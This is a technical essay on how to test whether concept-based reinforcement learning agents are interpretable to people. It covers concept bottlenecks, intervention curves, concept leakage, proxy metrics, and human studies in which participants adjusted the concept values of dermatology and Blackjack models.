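# Testing with people whether concept-based explanations of AI agents are interpretable

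## Concept-based agents and what it means to understand one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its surroundings (the state) and picks an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number (the reward) that is higher when it is doing better. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than early ones. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, and a person can't tell from its weights why the agent chose a particular action.

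Concept-based agents are designed to make the policy readable. Such an agent first works out the values of a list of concepts, which are named properties of the state that a person can recognise ("the door is open"), and then picks its action from those values. Researchers often treat the result as interpretable by design. For example, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) list "interpretability is built into the model" as the first advantage of this approach in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. This is a claim about whether people can interpret the agent, and it may hold for some agents but not others. Testing it requires first understanding how these agents work and then defining "interpretable".

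### The concept bottleneck

The design comes from image classification. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) wanted a radiologist to be able to check whether a model that grades knee arthritis would still predict severe disease if it had not detected a bone spur in the X-ray. An ordinary network has no specific unit for bone spurs that the radiologist could change to find out. The researchers therefore resized one layer to have one unit per concept (10 clinical concepts for the knees, and 112 attributes such as wing colour for a second task on birds) and trained each unit to match its concept. All the information the network uses for its answer has to pass through this layer, which is called the concept bottleneck.

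For an agent, the same construction gives

action = f(g(state))

where g, the concept predictor, turns the state (often an image) into concept values, and f turns the concept values into an action. In practice f usually gives a probability for each action. If the agent then picks at random according to those probabilities, even someone who understood it perfectly would sometimes predict the wrong action.

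Early work on concept-based agents dealt with teams. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play tag, with concepts such as which opponent to pursue and whether that opponent is in range. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, called his agents concept bottleneck policies and overwrote their concept values to find out which team members were coordinating and which were lazy.

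The usual training loss, as Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, write it, has two terms:

loss = L_reward + λ · L_concept

L_reward is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which training lowers to increase the agent's reward. L_concept falls as the outputs of g get closer to the true concept values, and the weight λ sets how much it counts relative to L_reward. At λ = 0, nothing ties a unit to the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues point out that even with a positive λ, training f and g together lets the network adjust its version of a concept where that helps with the task. Ye and colleagues avoid joint training, mainly because it needs a concept label for every state the agent encounters. They train g on a small labelled set, freeze it, train f on reward alone, and repeat. In one of their environments, this took 300 labels, while joint training took about 4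 million.

Some agents described as concept-based are designed to act on more than their concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues distinguish "hard" models, in which f receives only the concepts, from "soft" models, in which f also receives extra information through a residual channel. The residual helps when there are too few concepts for the agent to play well. But a person may then know every concept value and still lack part of what the action depends on. Zabounidis and colleagues suppose that interpretability declines as the residual grows, which seems right, but they leave a full analysis to others.

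### An agent with a key and a door

A small example makes the rest easier to discuss. An agent stands in a grid of cells. It must fetch a key, use the key to open a door, and reach a goal on the other side. Its bottleneck has three yes/no concepts: holding the key, facing the door, door open. Three such concepts have eight possible combinations of values, and four lines are enough to give the action for all of them:

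| Holding the key | Facing the door | Door open | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes or no | no | fetch the key |
| yes | no | no | go to the door |
| yes | yes | no | open the door |
| yes or no | yes or no | yes | go to the goal |

This table is f written out in full. The concept predictor g is still a neural network that takes an image of the grid as input. It may get a concept wrong, and the agent then uses the wrong row of the table.

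The actions must be whole errands ("fetch the key") rather than single moves, because f gives the same output for any two states with the same concept values. An agent with only these three concepts could not turn left when the key is on its left and right when the key is on its right. Raman and colleagues base their method for choosing concepts on this fact. They consider a concept relevant to the decision if removing it would make the agent confuse states that call for different actions. Without "facing the door", for instance, the agent could not distinguish the second line of the table from the third.

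The table is also much easier to read than a real agent's would be. The key-and-door agent that Ye and colleagues trained in DoorKey, a standard test environment, picks single moves and has 12 concepts: the coordinates of the agent, the key and the door, the direction the agent faces, whether the door is open, and whether each of the four neighbouring cells is free. No concept records whether the agent is holding the key. The labelling instructions give a key that is no longer on the grid the coordinates (0, 0), and a reader has to work out from this that the agent has picked it up. The concepts' values can be combined in about 2.9 million ways. Most of these combinations can never occur, but a table of the rest would still be far too long to read. Nobody writes one, because f in this agent is a small neural network with two layers of 64 units.

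The bottleneck makes the inputs to the agent's decision readable, but not necessarily the decision itself. A person can look at the 12 values and know how the agent represents the situation, yet be unable to predict what it will do next. Using fewer concepts may help, and Raman and colleagues give this as one reason for selecting them automatically. However, they select the set by how much reward the agent can earn with it, and a set that is good for reward may not be easy for people to reason with.

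### Built-in and read-out concepts

In all the agents so far, the designer put the concepts into the policy before training. Researchers can also look for concepts in a network that was trained without them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. They guessed that an agent that plans ahead would track, for every square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it (or "never", in either case). They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to recover these two concepts from the network's internal activations. The smallest probes had 160 parameters and saw only the activations belonging to one square. They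 did far better than probes that received the raw board, which suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had computed the concepts. The researchers then altered these internal representations and steered the agent into following a different plan.

Read-out concepts can therefore affect behaviour just as built-in ones do, but without the guarantee that nothing else affects it. The rest of the network's activity still influences the action, so a person who knows the value of every probe knows only part of what determines the action. How large a part has to be measured separately. The network may also never have learned the concept that a probe is meant to detect. Koh and colleagues tried probes on an ordinary bird classifier and got about 9% of the concept values wrong, compared with about 3% for their bottleneck models.

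Another peculiarity of the Sokoban concepts is that they describe what the agent is going to do, whereas a concept like "the door is open" describes the world. A participant who sees "the agent will push a box off this square to the left" on the screen already has much of the answer.

### Agents built on language models

The phrase "concept-based" has lately reached agents built on large language models, but the readable concepts have not come with it, at least in the clearest recent case. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CB-Agent*, work with text games and simulated household tasks. At each step their agent has a set of candidate actions, and it scores each one as

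score(action) = log prior(action) + α · φ(action)

Here the prior is the probability the language model assigns to the action, corrected for length, φ is a list of numbers taken from the model's last hidden layer, and α is a list of weights fitted to the choices in expert demonstrations. In the paper, a concept is the vector α.

α has one entry for each coordinate of the hidden layer, plus one more, and no entry has a name or a stated meaning. The paper examines its contents only through a two-dimensional map, on which vectors fitted to the same type of task tend to fall near one another. This is some evidence that α captures something about the task, and α does affect performance, since setting it to zero lowers the success rate on the household tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points. But it gives a participant nothing to reason from. It is also not a bottleneck, because the prior influences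 the decision without passing through it. The paper does not claim that people can interpret α and reports no test of whether they can. The agent resembles the key-and-door agent only in the vocabulary used to describe it.

### Understanding as prediction

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. This definition is reasonable, but it doesn't specify what an experiment should measure. Under a narrower definition that does, an agent is interpretable to a group of people to the extent that they can correctly predict what it does, given its concepts and whatever else they have seen of it.

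Prediction comes in two forms. In forward prediction, the person sees a state and predicts the agent's action in it. For example, if the agent holds the key but is not facing the door, and the door is shut, the correct prediction is that it goes to the door. The right answer is whatever the agent does, even when that is a mistake. Doshi-Velez and Kim stress that people must simulate the model's output "regardless of the true output". If the agent wrongly registers the door as open and heads for the goal, a participant who answers "open the door" has predicted incorrectly, even though that is the right move in the puzzle.

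In counterfactual prediction, the person learns of a change and predicts what the agent would do after it. For example, they might be told that the situation is the same except that the concept "door open" is now yes, and the correct prediction might be that the agent goes to the goal. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a similarly named task that works in reverse, in which participants see an input and an output and must say what would have to change to produce a different output. They allow for "related variants", and the task described here is one of them. Study designers can choose from many other tasks.

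Counterfactual questions need careful wording. Koh and colleagues emphasise that their interventions change the model's predicted value for a concept, not the concept in reality. If an experimenter sets "door open" to yes while the door is shut, the agent heads for the goal and walks into the closed door. A participant who imagines that the door is open will predict the first action correctly but get everything after it wrong.

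Counterfactual prediction is worth testing because people can predict an agent forward without understanding how its concepts affect its actions. In the table, changing "door open" changes the action whatever the other two values are. Changing "facing the door" matters only if the agent has the key and the door is shut, which is two of the eight combinations. Someone who has watched the agent play could predict it well in familiar situations without noticing either pattern. People also already know that keys open doors, and may predict the agent forward from common sense alone. Counterfactual questions cover combinations that seldom or never come up in play, where familiarity with the agent's usual behavior helps less.

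Real agents show the same unevenness. In two DoorKey situations that Ye and colleagues illustrate, changing the "door open" concept alone changed the action. *Prism* (2026) describes an agent for the board game Go that assigns a concept to each state; overriding the concept changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. This shows that the concepts influence the moves, but not that a person could predict in which trials the move would change, or what the new move would be. A person who answered "it changes" every time would have been right in 69.4% of the trials.

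Defining understanding as prediction has drawbacks. People may predict well for reasons they can't put into words, and they may predict badly because the screen showed too much rather than because the agent was obscure. But predictions can be scored as right or wrong, unlike several quantities that are easily confused with understanding in this sense.

Trusting an agent is different from understanding it. Doshi-Velez and Kim list trust, along with usability, as a separate property that interpretability may help one to check. Ye and colleagues warn that an agent's apparent transparency may mislead people into trusting flawed decisions. Liking an explanation is different from both trust and understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider asking people which of two explanations is better a basic test of face validity.

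An agent can earn a high reward even when its concepts are inaccurate. When Ye and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o supply the concept labels in DoorKey, the trained agent earned 83% of the maximum reward, but 31% of its concept values were wrong. Anyone using those values to learn about the room would have been badly misinformed. A person working with the agent might also do well by ignoring it, so their performance doesn't show that they understand it.

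### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability by how much of the real situation they keep.

Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, or part of it. For example, doctors might make diagnoses with the system's help while evaluators measure whether they catch more errors. A natural baseline is how well the same users do with explanations written by another person. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence but is also the most expensive.

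Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified version of the real task. Lay participants can take part, which makes larger samples affordable, and the experimenter can control how hard the task is. Forward and counterfactual prediction are examples, and a study of the key-and-door agent would be another. However, success on a simplified task may not carry over to the real one.

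Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It computes a proxy for human understanding, such as how few features a model uses. For concept-based agents, the usual proxy is how much correcting wrong concept values raises the reward. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate for types of models that have already been validated with people, but they also allow them when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

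Much of the work on concept-based agents uses this level of evaluation without the earlier validation. Raman and colleagues simulate user corrections by fixing a random half of the concepts. Ye and colleagues add artificial errors to the concepts and have a program remove them. Both procedures measure something real about the agent, but neither tests whether a person understands it.

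## Scoring an agent by correcting its concepts

The usual proxy began as a simulation of a person working with a model. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur could correct that one value and get a more accurate grade for the knee. Koh and colleagues replaced the radiologist with a program that looks up a concept's true value and substitutes it for the predicted one. Correcting two of the ten concepts this way cut the model's typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. An intervention curve plots a model's accuracy, or an agent's reward, against the number of concepts corrected.

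### Making the curve

Ye and colleagues test LICORICE, their training method, in four steps:

1. Add errors. While the trained agent plays, a program changes some of its concept values at random before they reach f, the part that picks the action.
2. Correct each concept alone. The program keeps one concept at its true value throughout play, leaves the errors in the others, and records how much the reward rises.
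3. Rank the concepts by that rise.
4. Correct cumulatively. The program corrects the top concept, then the top two, and so on until every value is true, recording the reward each time.

Researchers have to introduce the errors because these agents make few of their own, and correcting a value that is already right changes nothing. The LICORICE agent got about 5% of its concept values wrong in DoorKey and almost none in DynamicObstacles, a small grid in which the agent must avoid moving balls.

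Ye and colleagues ran the test in four environments. In one, a version of CartPole, the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Its four concepts are continuous numbers, and the program added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each. The other three environments have discrete concepts, and the program changed each value with probability 0.2. If every change makes a value wrong, an agent with 12 concepts has all of them right at only about 7% of steps (0.8¹²). The noise lowered the reward substantially, and the reward rose again as the corrections accumulated. Ye and colleagues conclude that their method supports interventions.

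The shape of such a curve also depends on choices that have little to do with the agent, such as how the noise is scaled. In CartPole, the pole's tilt ranges from about −0.21 to 0.21 and the cart's position from −2.4 to 2.4. The same amount of noise is therefore much larger relative to the tilt's range than to the position's. Correcting the tilt will then look valuable partly because its errors were relatively larger.

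The order of correction also matters, so two curves are comparable only if both the errors and the order match. Koh and colleagues corrected their bird concepts in random order, so many of their corrections were probably to concepts irrelevant to the image. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) start with the concept whose prediction is least certain, which they find works much better than a random order.

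### Corrections as a test of concept selection

Raman and colleagues use corrections to compare ways of choosing concepts. Their simulated user fixes a random half of the chosen concepts, with perfect accuracy. To give the user errors to fix, they weakened the agents in three of their four environments by cutting training short. For example, they trained the concept predictors for one pass through the data instead of 25. They did not weaken the CartPole agent, whose concept predictors were already the least accurate.

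After the corrections, agents with decision-relevant concepts earned more reward than agents with concepts from the best alternative method. The lead was 40% in CartPole, 87% in MiniGrid (the family of grid worlds that includes DoorKey), 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. These percentages compare one corrected agent with another, so they don't measure the benefit of correcting. In CartPole, correcting half the concepts raised the decision-relevant agent's own reward by only 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. So unless the corrections made the alternatives worse, the lead in CartPole was already about 31% before the corrections (1.40 / 1.07).

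The paper also contains a theorem about interventions. It relies on the abstraction error of a concept set, which is the largest difference in the long-run value of any action between two states with the same concept values. Write V(C, δ) for the expected reward of the best policy that uses concept set C when its concept predictor has accuracy δ. If C has an abstraction error no larger than that of C′, the theorem states that

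V(C, δ) ≥ V(C′, δ)

at whatever accuracy δ the corrections produce. The proof needs two assumptions. One is that the inequality holds when all concept values are right. The other is that a set which does at least as well as another at some accuracy also does at least as well at every lower accuracy. Put together, these give the theorem in a single step, so nearly all of its content is in the assumptions.

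The theorem also ranks rewards, not gains in reward. Suppose corrections raise one agent's reward from 60 to 70 and a rival's from 50 to 69. The rival's reward is lower both before and after the corrections, as the theorem requires, but it rises almost twice as much. Raman and colleagues nevertheless read the theorem as showing that policies with more decision-relevant concepts benefit more from the same human effort. But one condition they give for their second assumption is that V is the sum of a part that depends only on the concept set and a part that depends only on accuracy. Under that condition, the same rise in accuracy adds the same reward for every concept set, so well-chosen concepts get no extra benefit from corrections.

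### What a rising curve establishes

If f ignored a concept, setting that concept to its true value would have no effect. A rise in the curve therefore shows that the agent's choices depend on the corrected concepts and that true values improve those choices. In a strict bottleneck, the action depends on the concept layer by design, and the curve shows which concepts matter and how much. A "soft" agent has no such guarantee, so a flat curve may mean that the action depends mostly on the residual.

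The curve can also reveal when a model's concept values don't match their labels. Koh and colleagues trained one knee model with so little weight on the concept loss that its bottleneck values did not match the clinical concepts well. Substituting the true values made this model slightly worse. Anyone reading the bottleneck values as clinical facts would have been misled, and the test revealed this mismatch without human participants.

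Accuracy at the far end of the curve, where every concept has been corrected, shows whether the concept set is sufficient for the task. In one classifier of celebrity photographs that Singhi and colleagues tested, accuracy stayed below 38% even after they corrected all eight concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, could identify the cause of such a shortfall because they generated their images from a rule they had chosen. Their models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types according to body parts. In one version, 40% of the test robots had a kind of foot that never appeared in training and had no concept of its own. Correcting the listed concepts could not supply the missing one, and a standard bottleneck model with every concept corrected was right on 77% of those robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

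### Names, rules and false values

Calculating an intervention curve requires concept values and rewards, but not the concepts' names. Renaming "holding the key" to "door open" and "door open" to "C47" would leave the curve unchanged but confuse a person reading the screen.

*Prism* comes close to this situation. Its concepts are 64 clusters of similar internal activations from a Go-playing agent. An algorithm formed the clusters, and each has a number but no name. The clusters matter to play. Cluster C16 covered 15.4% of positions, and replacing the agent's moves in those positions with random legal ones cut its win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Doing the same for C47, the most common cluster at 33.0% of positions, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 points. But a person told that a position has moved from C47 to C16 learns nothing about the board. Rerunning the algorithm from another random start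 also produces different numbers and only partly the same groups. The paper leaves describing the concepts in words to future work.

Even when the concepts have perfect names, the rule that turns them into actions can be easy or hard to follow, and correcting the concepts can improve the agent's actions more when the rule is harder to follow. For example, suppose two agents each use three yes/no concepts, A, B and C, to choose between two actions, and each concept is equally likely to be yes or no. The copying agent takes the first action when A is yes and ignores the other two concepts. The parity agent takes the first action when an odd number of the three are yes. Both agents always act correctly when their concept values are right, but each value has an independent 20% chance of being wrong.

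The copying agent acts correctly whenever A is right, which is 80% of the time. Correcting A raises its accuracy to 100%, and further corrections have no effect.

The parity agent acts correctly whenever the number of errors is even, because two errors cancel out. The chance of no errors is 0.8³ = 0.512 and the chance of exactly two is 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.096, so the agent acts correctly with probability 60.8%. After one correction, two values can still be wrong, and the probability is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. It rises to 80% after two corrections and 100% after three.

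The table adds a majority agent, which takes the first action when at least two of the concepts are yes. The last column gives the share of cases in which flipping one randomly picked concept changes the action.

| Agent | No corrections | One | Two | Three | Total gain (points) | Flips that change the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 | 33% |
| Majority | 75.2% | 82% | 90% | 100% | 24.8 | 50% |
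| Parity | 60.8% | 68% | 80% | 100% | 39.2 | 100% |

The parity agent has the highest total gain of the three, but it is surely the hardest to predict for someone who learns by watching. Whatever the values of A and B, the two actions are equally likely, and the same holds for any other single concept or pair. A person has to consider all three concepts at once and realize that the rule depends on counting. Someone who already knows the rule can apply it, but still has to read three values instead of the one needed for the copying agent. The parity agent's total gain is large because errors harm its performance so much, which has little to do with whether a person can follow it.

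The copying agent does improve faster, so a score that gives credit for early improvement, such as the area under the curve that Singhi and colleagues report, would rank it first. That happens to be the right order here, but speed doesn't measure understanding either, because an agent that always does the opposite of what A's name suggests has exactly the same curve as the copying agent.

The number of corrections needed can also fall while the rule stays the same. Singhi and colleagues froze a trained bird classifier and added a small network that updates the remaining concepts after each correction. If a user confirms that the wing is white, for example, the network may raise the value for a white belly. The classifier then needed about 16 corrections, instead of about 24, to reach 93.9% accuracy. But f is unchanged, so it is no easier to learn, and a person who changes one concept now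 has to allow for changes in others.

The parity rule also casts doubt on the second assumption of the theorem on interventions, under which the ranking of concept sets carries over to lower accuracies. Raman and colleagues suggest that this assumption holds when concepts err independently. Suppose the correct action is the parity of A, B and C, and a fourth concept, D, matches the correct action in 95% of states. With true values, a policy that uses A, B and C is always right, and one that uses D is right 95% of the time. If each concept independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the parity policy's accuracy falls to 60.8%, while that of the policy using D falls only to 77%. The ranking reverses, so independence alone can't justify the assumption.

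A correction always sets a concept to its true value, so it never tests what the agent would do if given a false value. The errors added at the start do give f false values, but the score records only the average reward. Two agents might react differently to a false "door open", one by walking into the door and the other by turning on the spot, and still get the same score if they waste the same number of steps.

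### Concept leakage

Another problem is how models store concept values. A concept predictor usually produces a number, such as 0.83 for "door open", and many models pass this number to f without rounding it to yes. Suppose the predictor tends to give 0.83 when the key is on the left and 0.91 when it is on the right. During training, f can then learn to use this difference to infer where the key is. This is called concept leakage, because the number gives f information beyond the concept's stated meaning. A participant who sees "door open: yes" on a screen doesn't have that information, and even the exact number would mean little to them.

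The agents discussed here differ in how exposed they are to leakage. Raman and colleagues keep the unrounded scores "to preserve information", which leaves room for it. Ye and colleagues pass on only the most probable value of each discrete concept, which prevents this kind of leakage for those concepts, but they still pass on the continuous values in CartPole unchanged.

Leakage distorts the intervention curve because correcting a wrong concept value also removes any other information that value encoded. The curve shows only the combined effect, so a model that relies on leakage can perform worse as its concepts become more accurate.

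Skirzyński and colleagues observed this in the robot task. They trained a standard bottleneck model on concept labels from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When they then substituted true values, with no limit on the number of corrections, its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, they gave each model its own answers back, rounded to yes or no. Rounding never switched an answer between yes and no, yet accuracy dropped by a similar amount. The loss must therefore have come mainly from removing the extra information in the unrounded answers. When the model had learned from accurate concept labels, the true values helped more than its own rounded answers did. The researchers report the same drop on two real datasets.

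This control is simple enough that every intervention curve for an agent with yes/no concepts should include it. The experimenter rounds all the concept values without correcting any and measures the reward. The difference in reward between the original agent and the rounded one estimates how much the agent depends on leakage (and on any other mismatch between rounded values and the values f was trained on). The difference between the rounded agent and the corrected one is the effect of correcting the wrong values.

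Someone also has to decide which number stands for "yes". In the bird classifiers where f received unrounded scores, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the values seen in training for "yes" and the 5th for "no". They suspected that this arbitrary choice was one reason corrections helped these models less. Training a version whose f received probabilities instead made corrections work better, which improved the curve, but it also raised the error without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%.

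### Other scores computed without people

Concept accuracy, the share of concept values that are correct, matters to anyone who reads those values as facts about the world. But it measures only g, not f. Koh and colleagues replaced f in their knee model with a simpler, linear function and found that corrections helped less, although concept and task accuracy were similar before any correction. They could not explain the result, and concluded that the two accuracies alone don't determine how well corrections will work.

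Average concept accuracy can also make a model look more reliable than it is on any one input. Skirzyński and colleagues built a second task in which a model checks Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. Blurring the images lowered each concept's accuracy by only a few points, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. For an agent with 12 concepts and a 5% error rate, such as LICORICE's DoorKey agent, about 46% of states would contain at least one wrong value if the errors were independent.

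The number of concepts is another common proxy. It correctly separates the copying agent from the parity agent, but it cannot separate the majority agent from the parity agent, since both use three concepts. The count also depends on how the researcher writes the concepts down. Ye and colleagues describe a key-and-door grid with 12 concepts, allowing several values per concept. Raman and colleagues use 44 yes/no concepts to describe much the same facts.

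A short list can also be an odd one. The method of Raman and colleagues picked 11 of those 44 concepts on average. They included three of the four directions the agent can face, one of the five concepts for the key's vertical position, and none for its horizontal position. A reader would learn whether the key is in one particular row, but nothing about its column.

The 69.4% figure from *Prism* is for a different proxy, how often changing a concept changes the action. The test tried five alternative concepts in each of 500 board positions. The rate varied widely between positions, with a median of 80%, and *Prism* suggests that some positions leave few sensible moves whatever the concept. Unlike a correction, this test uses false values. But a higher rate doesn't make an agent easier to predict. In the table above, the parity agent scores 100% and the copying agent 33%.

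By contrast, another agent in the same paper assigned every position to a single concept during play, yet won 98% of its games with what the paper describes as a constant-action strategy. Someone who had seen a few of its games might predict its moves well, but they would learn nothing from its concept, since it never changes.

The synthetic benchmarks of Skirzyński and colleagues are the most informative of these alternatives, because the researchers know the true rule and can change one condition at a time. One of their experiments forced the robot classifier to ignore whether a robot has knees, which its concept predictor could detect no better than chance. This made the classifier more accurate before any corrections. Correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted model. Scoring the models by this gain would therefore rank the unrestricted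 one higher, even though a person trying to predict the restricted one has one fewer body part to track.

They also tested corrections that are sometimes wrong. A simulated expert and a language model each gave the right value about 80% of the time. A standard bottleneck model recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections when the expert corrected it, but only 11% when the language model did. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on the knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, while the expert was equally accurate on every concept. Ye and colleagues and Raman and colleagues both assume perfect corrections, so their curves are best read as upper limits on what imperfect people could achieve with the same choice of concepts.

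The benchmarks have two gaps as tests of understanding. They contain classifiers, not agents that act over many steps, and the "expert" is a program rather than a person. The second gap might be easy to close, since the robots come from Williams and Lombrozo's experiments on how explanations help people discover concepts.

### Why compute proxies at all

Proxies are still useful, partly because they take less effort than studies with people. Raman and colleagues compared five ways of selecting concepts in four environments with six random seeds each, which comes to 120 agents for a single set of conditions. Recruiting people to study each agent would be impractical, and most of the agents wouldn't be worth the effort.

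Proxies are also repeatable. A program can run the same test on the same agent a year later, or on a slightly altered agent, without being influenced by the previous run, whereas a participant who has already studied an agent brings that knowledge to the next test. Proxies therefore suit the early stages of design, when the agent changes often.

These tests are most useful for rejecting bad models before anyone recruits participants. *Prism* applied the same clustering method to Breakout, a game that requires tracking a moving ball, and the agent's score fell from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, the level of random play. There is no need to ask people whether they understand that agent's concepts. The same is true of an agent that gets worse when the experimenter corrects its concepts, or one that loses much of its reward when the experimenter rounds its concept values. In each case, what a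 participant would see on the screen is a poor guide to what drives the agent's actions.

A flat curve is a weaker reason to reject an agent. The agent may ignore its concepts, but it's also possible that concept errors rarely change its actions, or that its concept predictor made few errors to correct. The cause is worth checking before discarding the agent.

Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. The parity agent would pass all of them, with a higher total gain and a higher rate of changed actions than either of the simpler agents. A proxy might still rank the agents that pass in the same order as people's predictions would, but the only way to find out is to score the same agents with both.

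## What happens when people inspect and change the concepts

Few researchers have let people, rather than programs, change a model's concept values. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran two such studies in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, which they describe as the first to analyse how people interact with concept bottleneck models on a shared task. Both models classify images, so neither is fully an agent, but one comes close because it suggests a move in Blackjack based on the cards.

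In the first study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged 10 photographs of skin lesions. Every photograph showed either a malignant melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. As a second opinion, participants saw the model's classification (malignant or not) and its values for 22 clinical concepts. They could change each value with a slider from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), which updated the classification. One of the two groups of participants also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model. The model classified 7 of the 10 photographs correctly.

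In the second study, 104 lay participants, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of Blackjack, a card game in which the player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. They played the first game alone, and a model suggested each move in the other 14. The model's concepts covered the player's total, whether the player had an ace worth 11, the dealer's first card, and whether the dealer had more than one card.

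Furby and colleagues divided these participants into eight groups, averaging 13 people each. Four groups had an accurate model, whose suggestions matched a standard strategy guide 98.9% of the time. The other four had a model that matched it only 81.3% of the time, because it had learned from cards with differently drawn aces and sevens. For each model, one group saw only the suggested move, one also saw the concept values, one had sliders as well, and one had sliders and saliency maps.

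### What participants did with the sliders

Many participants never used the sliders. In dermatology, 7 of the 12 used them. They made 93 changes across about 32 of the 120 judgements, and two people made almost 60 of those changes. In Blackjack, 23 of the 52 participants who had sliders used them. They made 243 changes, but on only about 60 moves in 728 games.

Furby and colleagues tried to separate corrections from exploration. They counted a change as error correction if the participant changed that concept only once in that case and left the slider near one end (at most 0.1 or at least 0.9). They counted everything else as "feature adjustment", meaning the participant was exploring or unsure whether the model was wrong. Under this rule, 48 of the 93 changes in dermatology and 83 of the 243 in Blackjack were error corrections. Because the rule relies only on how the slider moved, it misclassifies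 anyone who pushes a slider to the end once out of curiosity. But it does seem to capture a real difference in what people were doing, because error corrections made up 45% of the changes to the inaccurate Blackjack model and only 13% of the changes to the accurate one.

Only 14 of the 93 changes in dermatology (15%) and 29 of the 243 in Blackjack (12%) altered the model's answer. An unchanged answer tells a participant something about one concept in one situation, but it is a slow way to discover a rule the model follows. The key-and-door agent has the same problem with "facing the door", which seldom changes its action.

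The Blackjack concepts may have made exploration even harder. Because each slider runs from absent to present, the player's total is presumably split into several concepts, one for each possible total. To see what the model would do with 18 instead of 17, a participant would have to turn one concept off and another on. Between the two changes, the model would be responding to a hand with two totals or none.

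Participants used the sliders less as the studies went on, except when the Blackjack models had made concept errors, in which case they kept making about two changes per move. Furby and colleagues take the decline as a sign that participants had learned how the model behaves, but acknowledge that some of it may be the novelty wearing off. Asking participants a few questions at the end about what the model would do could have distinguished these explanations, since those who had just lost interest would probably have answered badly.

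The closing questionnaire can't distinguish them either. Participants rated the quality of the model's explanations, and their ratings hardly depended on whether they had seen any explanations. Among the groups with the accurate Blackjack model, the group that saw concept values gave an average rating of 0.78 out of 1, and the group that saw no explanations gave 0.74.

### Agreement with the model

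Furby and colleagues measured trust by agreement, or how often a participant's choice matched the model's. This did not test whether participants could predict the model's answer, because they saw it before choosing. A good Blackjack player will also agree with a good model because both follow the same strategy, even if the player knows nothing about how the model works.

There are also problems with the figures behind Furby and colleagues' conclusion that interventions increase agreement. In Blackjack, participants agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they used the sliders and 77.1% of the others. But the 86.7% includes matches with any answer the model gave during the move, before or after the changes, so a participant who got two different answers had two chances to match. Agreement with the model's first answer was almost the same whether or not participants went on to use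 the sliders (76.7% and 77.1%). When they did use them, they agreed with its last answer on 50 of the 60 moves (83.3%), compared with 46 for its first answer. Some of those participants may have adjusted the sliders until the model recommended what they already wanted to play. In dermatology, where there are only two verdicts, counting a match with any answer guarantees agreement once a change has flipped the verdict.

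The dermatology participants agreed with the model's first verdict in 81.8% of the cases where they left the sliders alone and 65.6% of those where they used them. Since the model was right about 70% of the photographs, Furby and colleagues argue that interventions helped people calibrate their trust. But people probably use the sliders when a verdict already looks wrong to them, in which case using the sliders didn't cause the disagreement. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy also isn't evidence of good judgement. With two possible verdicts and a model that is right 70% of the time, someone who agrees with it 70% of the time could be right in anywhere from 40% to 100% of cases, depending on which verdicts they accept.

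The paper also overstates how far the Blackjack participants' agreement with the models fell below the models' accuracy. It compares their average agreement of 77.3% with model accuracies of 99.8% and 96.4%, but those are the shares of concept values that the models got right. The models' suggested moves were right 98.9% and 81.3% of the time. Participants agreed with the inaccurate model on 74.6% of moves, so the gap for that model is about 7 points, not 22.

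In one comparison, people who saw the concept values agreed with the model more often. With the accurate model, agreement was 84.5% in the group that saw them and 79.8% in the group that saw only the suggested move. With the inaccurate model, the figures were 73.9% and 70.4%, and the paper reports p = 0.036 for the overall difference. But the effect is not very robust. Two more groups saw the accurate model's concept values, along with sliders. On moves where they didn't use the sliders, they agreed with the model 78.8% and 76.0% of the time, which is less than the group that saw no concepts.

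### Team accuracy

Team accuracy is how often the person made the right choice with the model's help. In Blackjack, this means the move in the strategy guide, whether or not it won the game:

| What participants had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concept values too | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders too, but did not use them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
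| Sliders too, and used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and saliency maps, but did not use the sliders | 83.4% | 83.5% |
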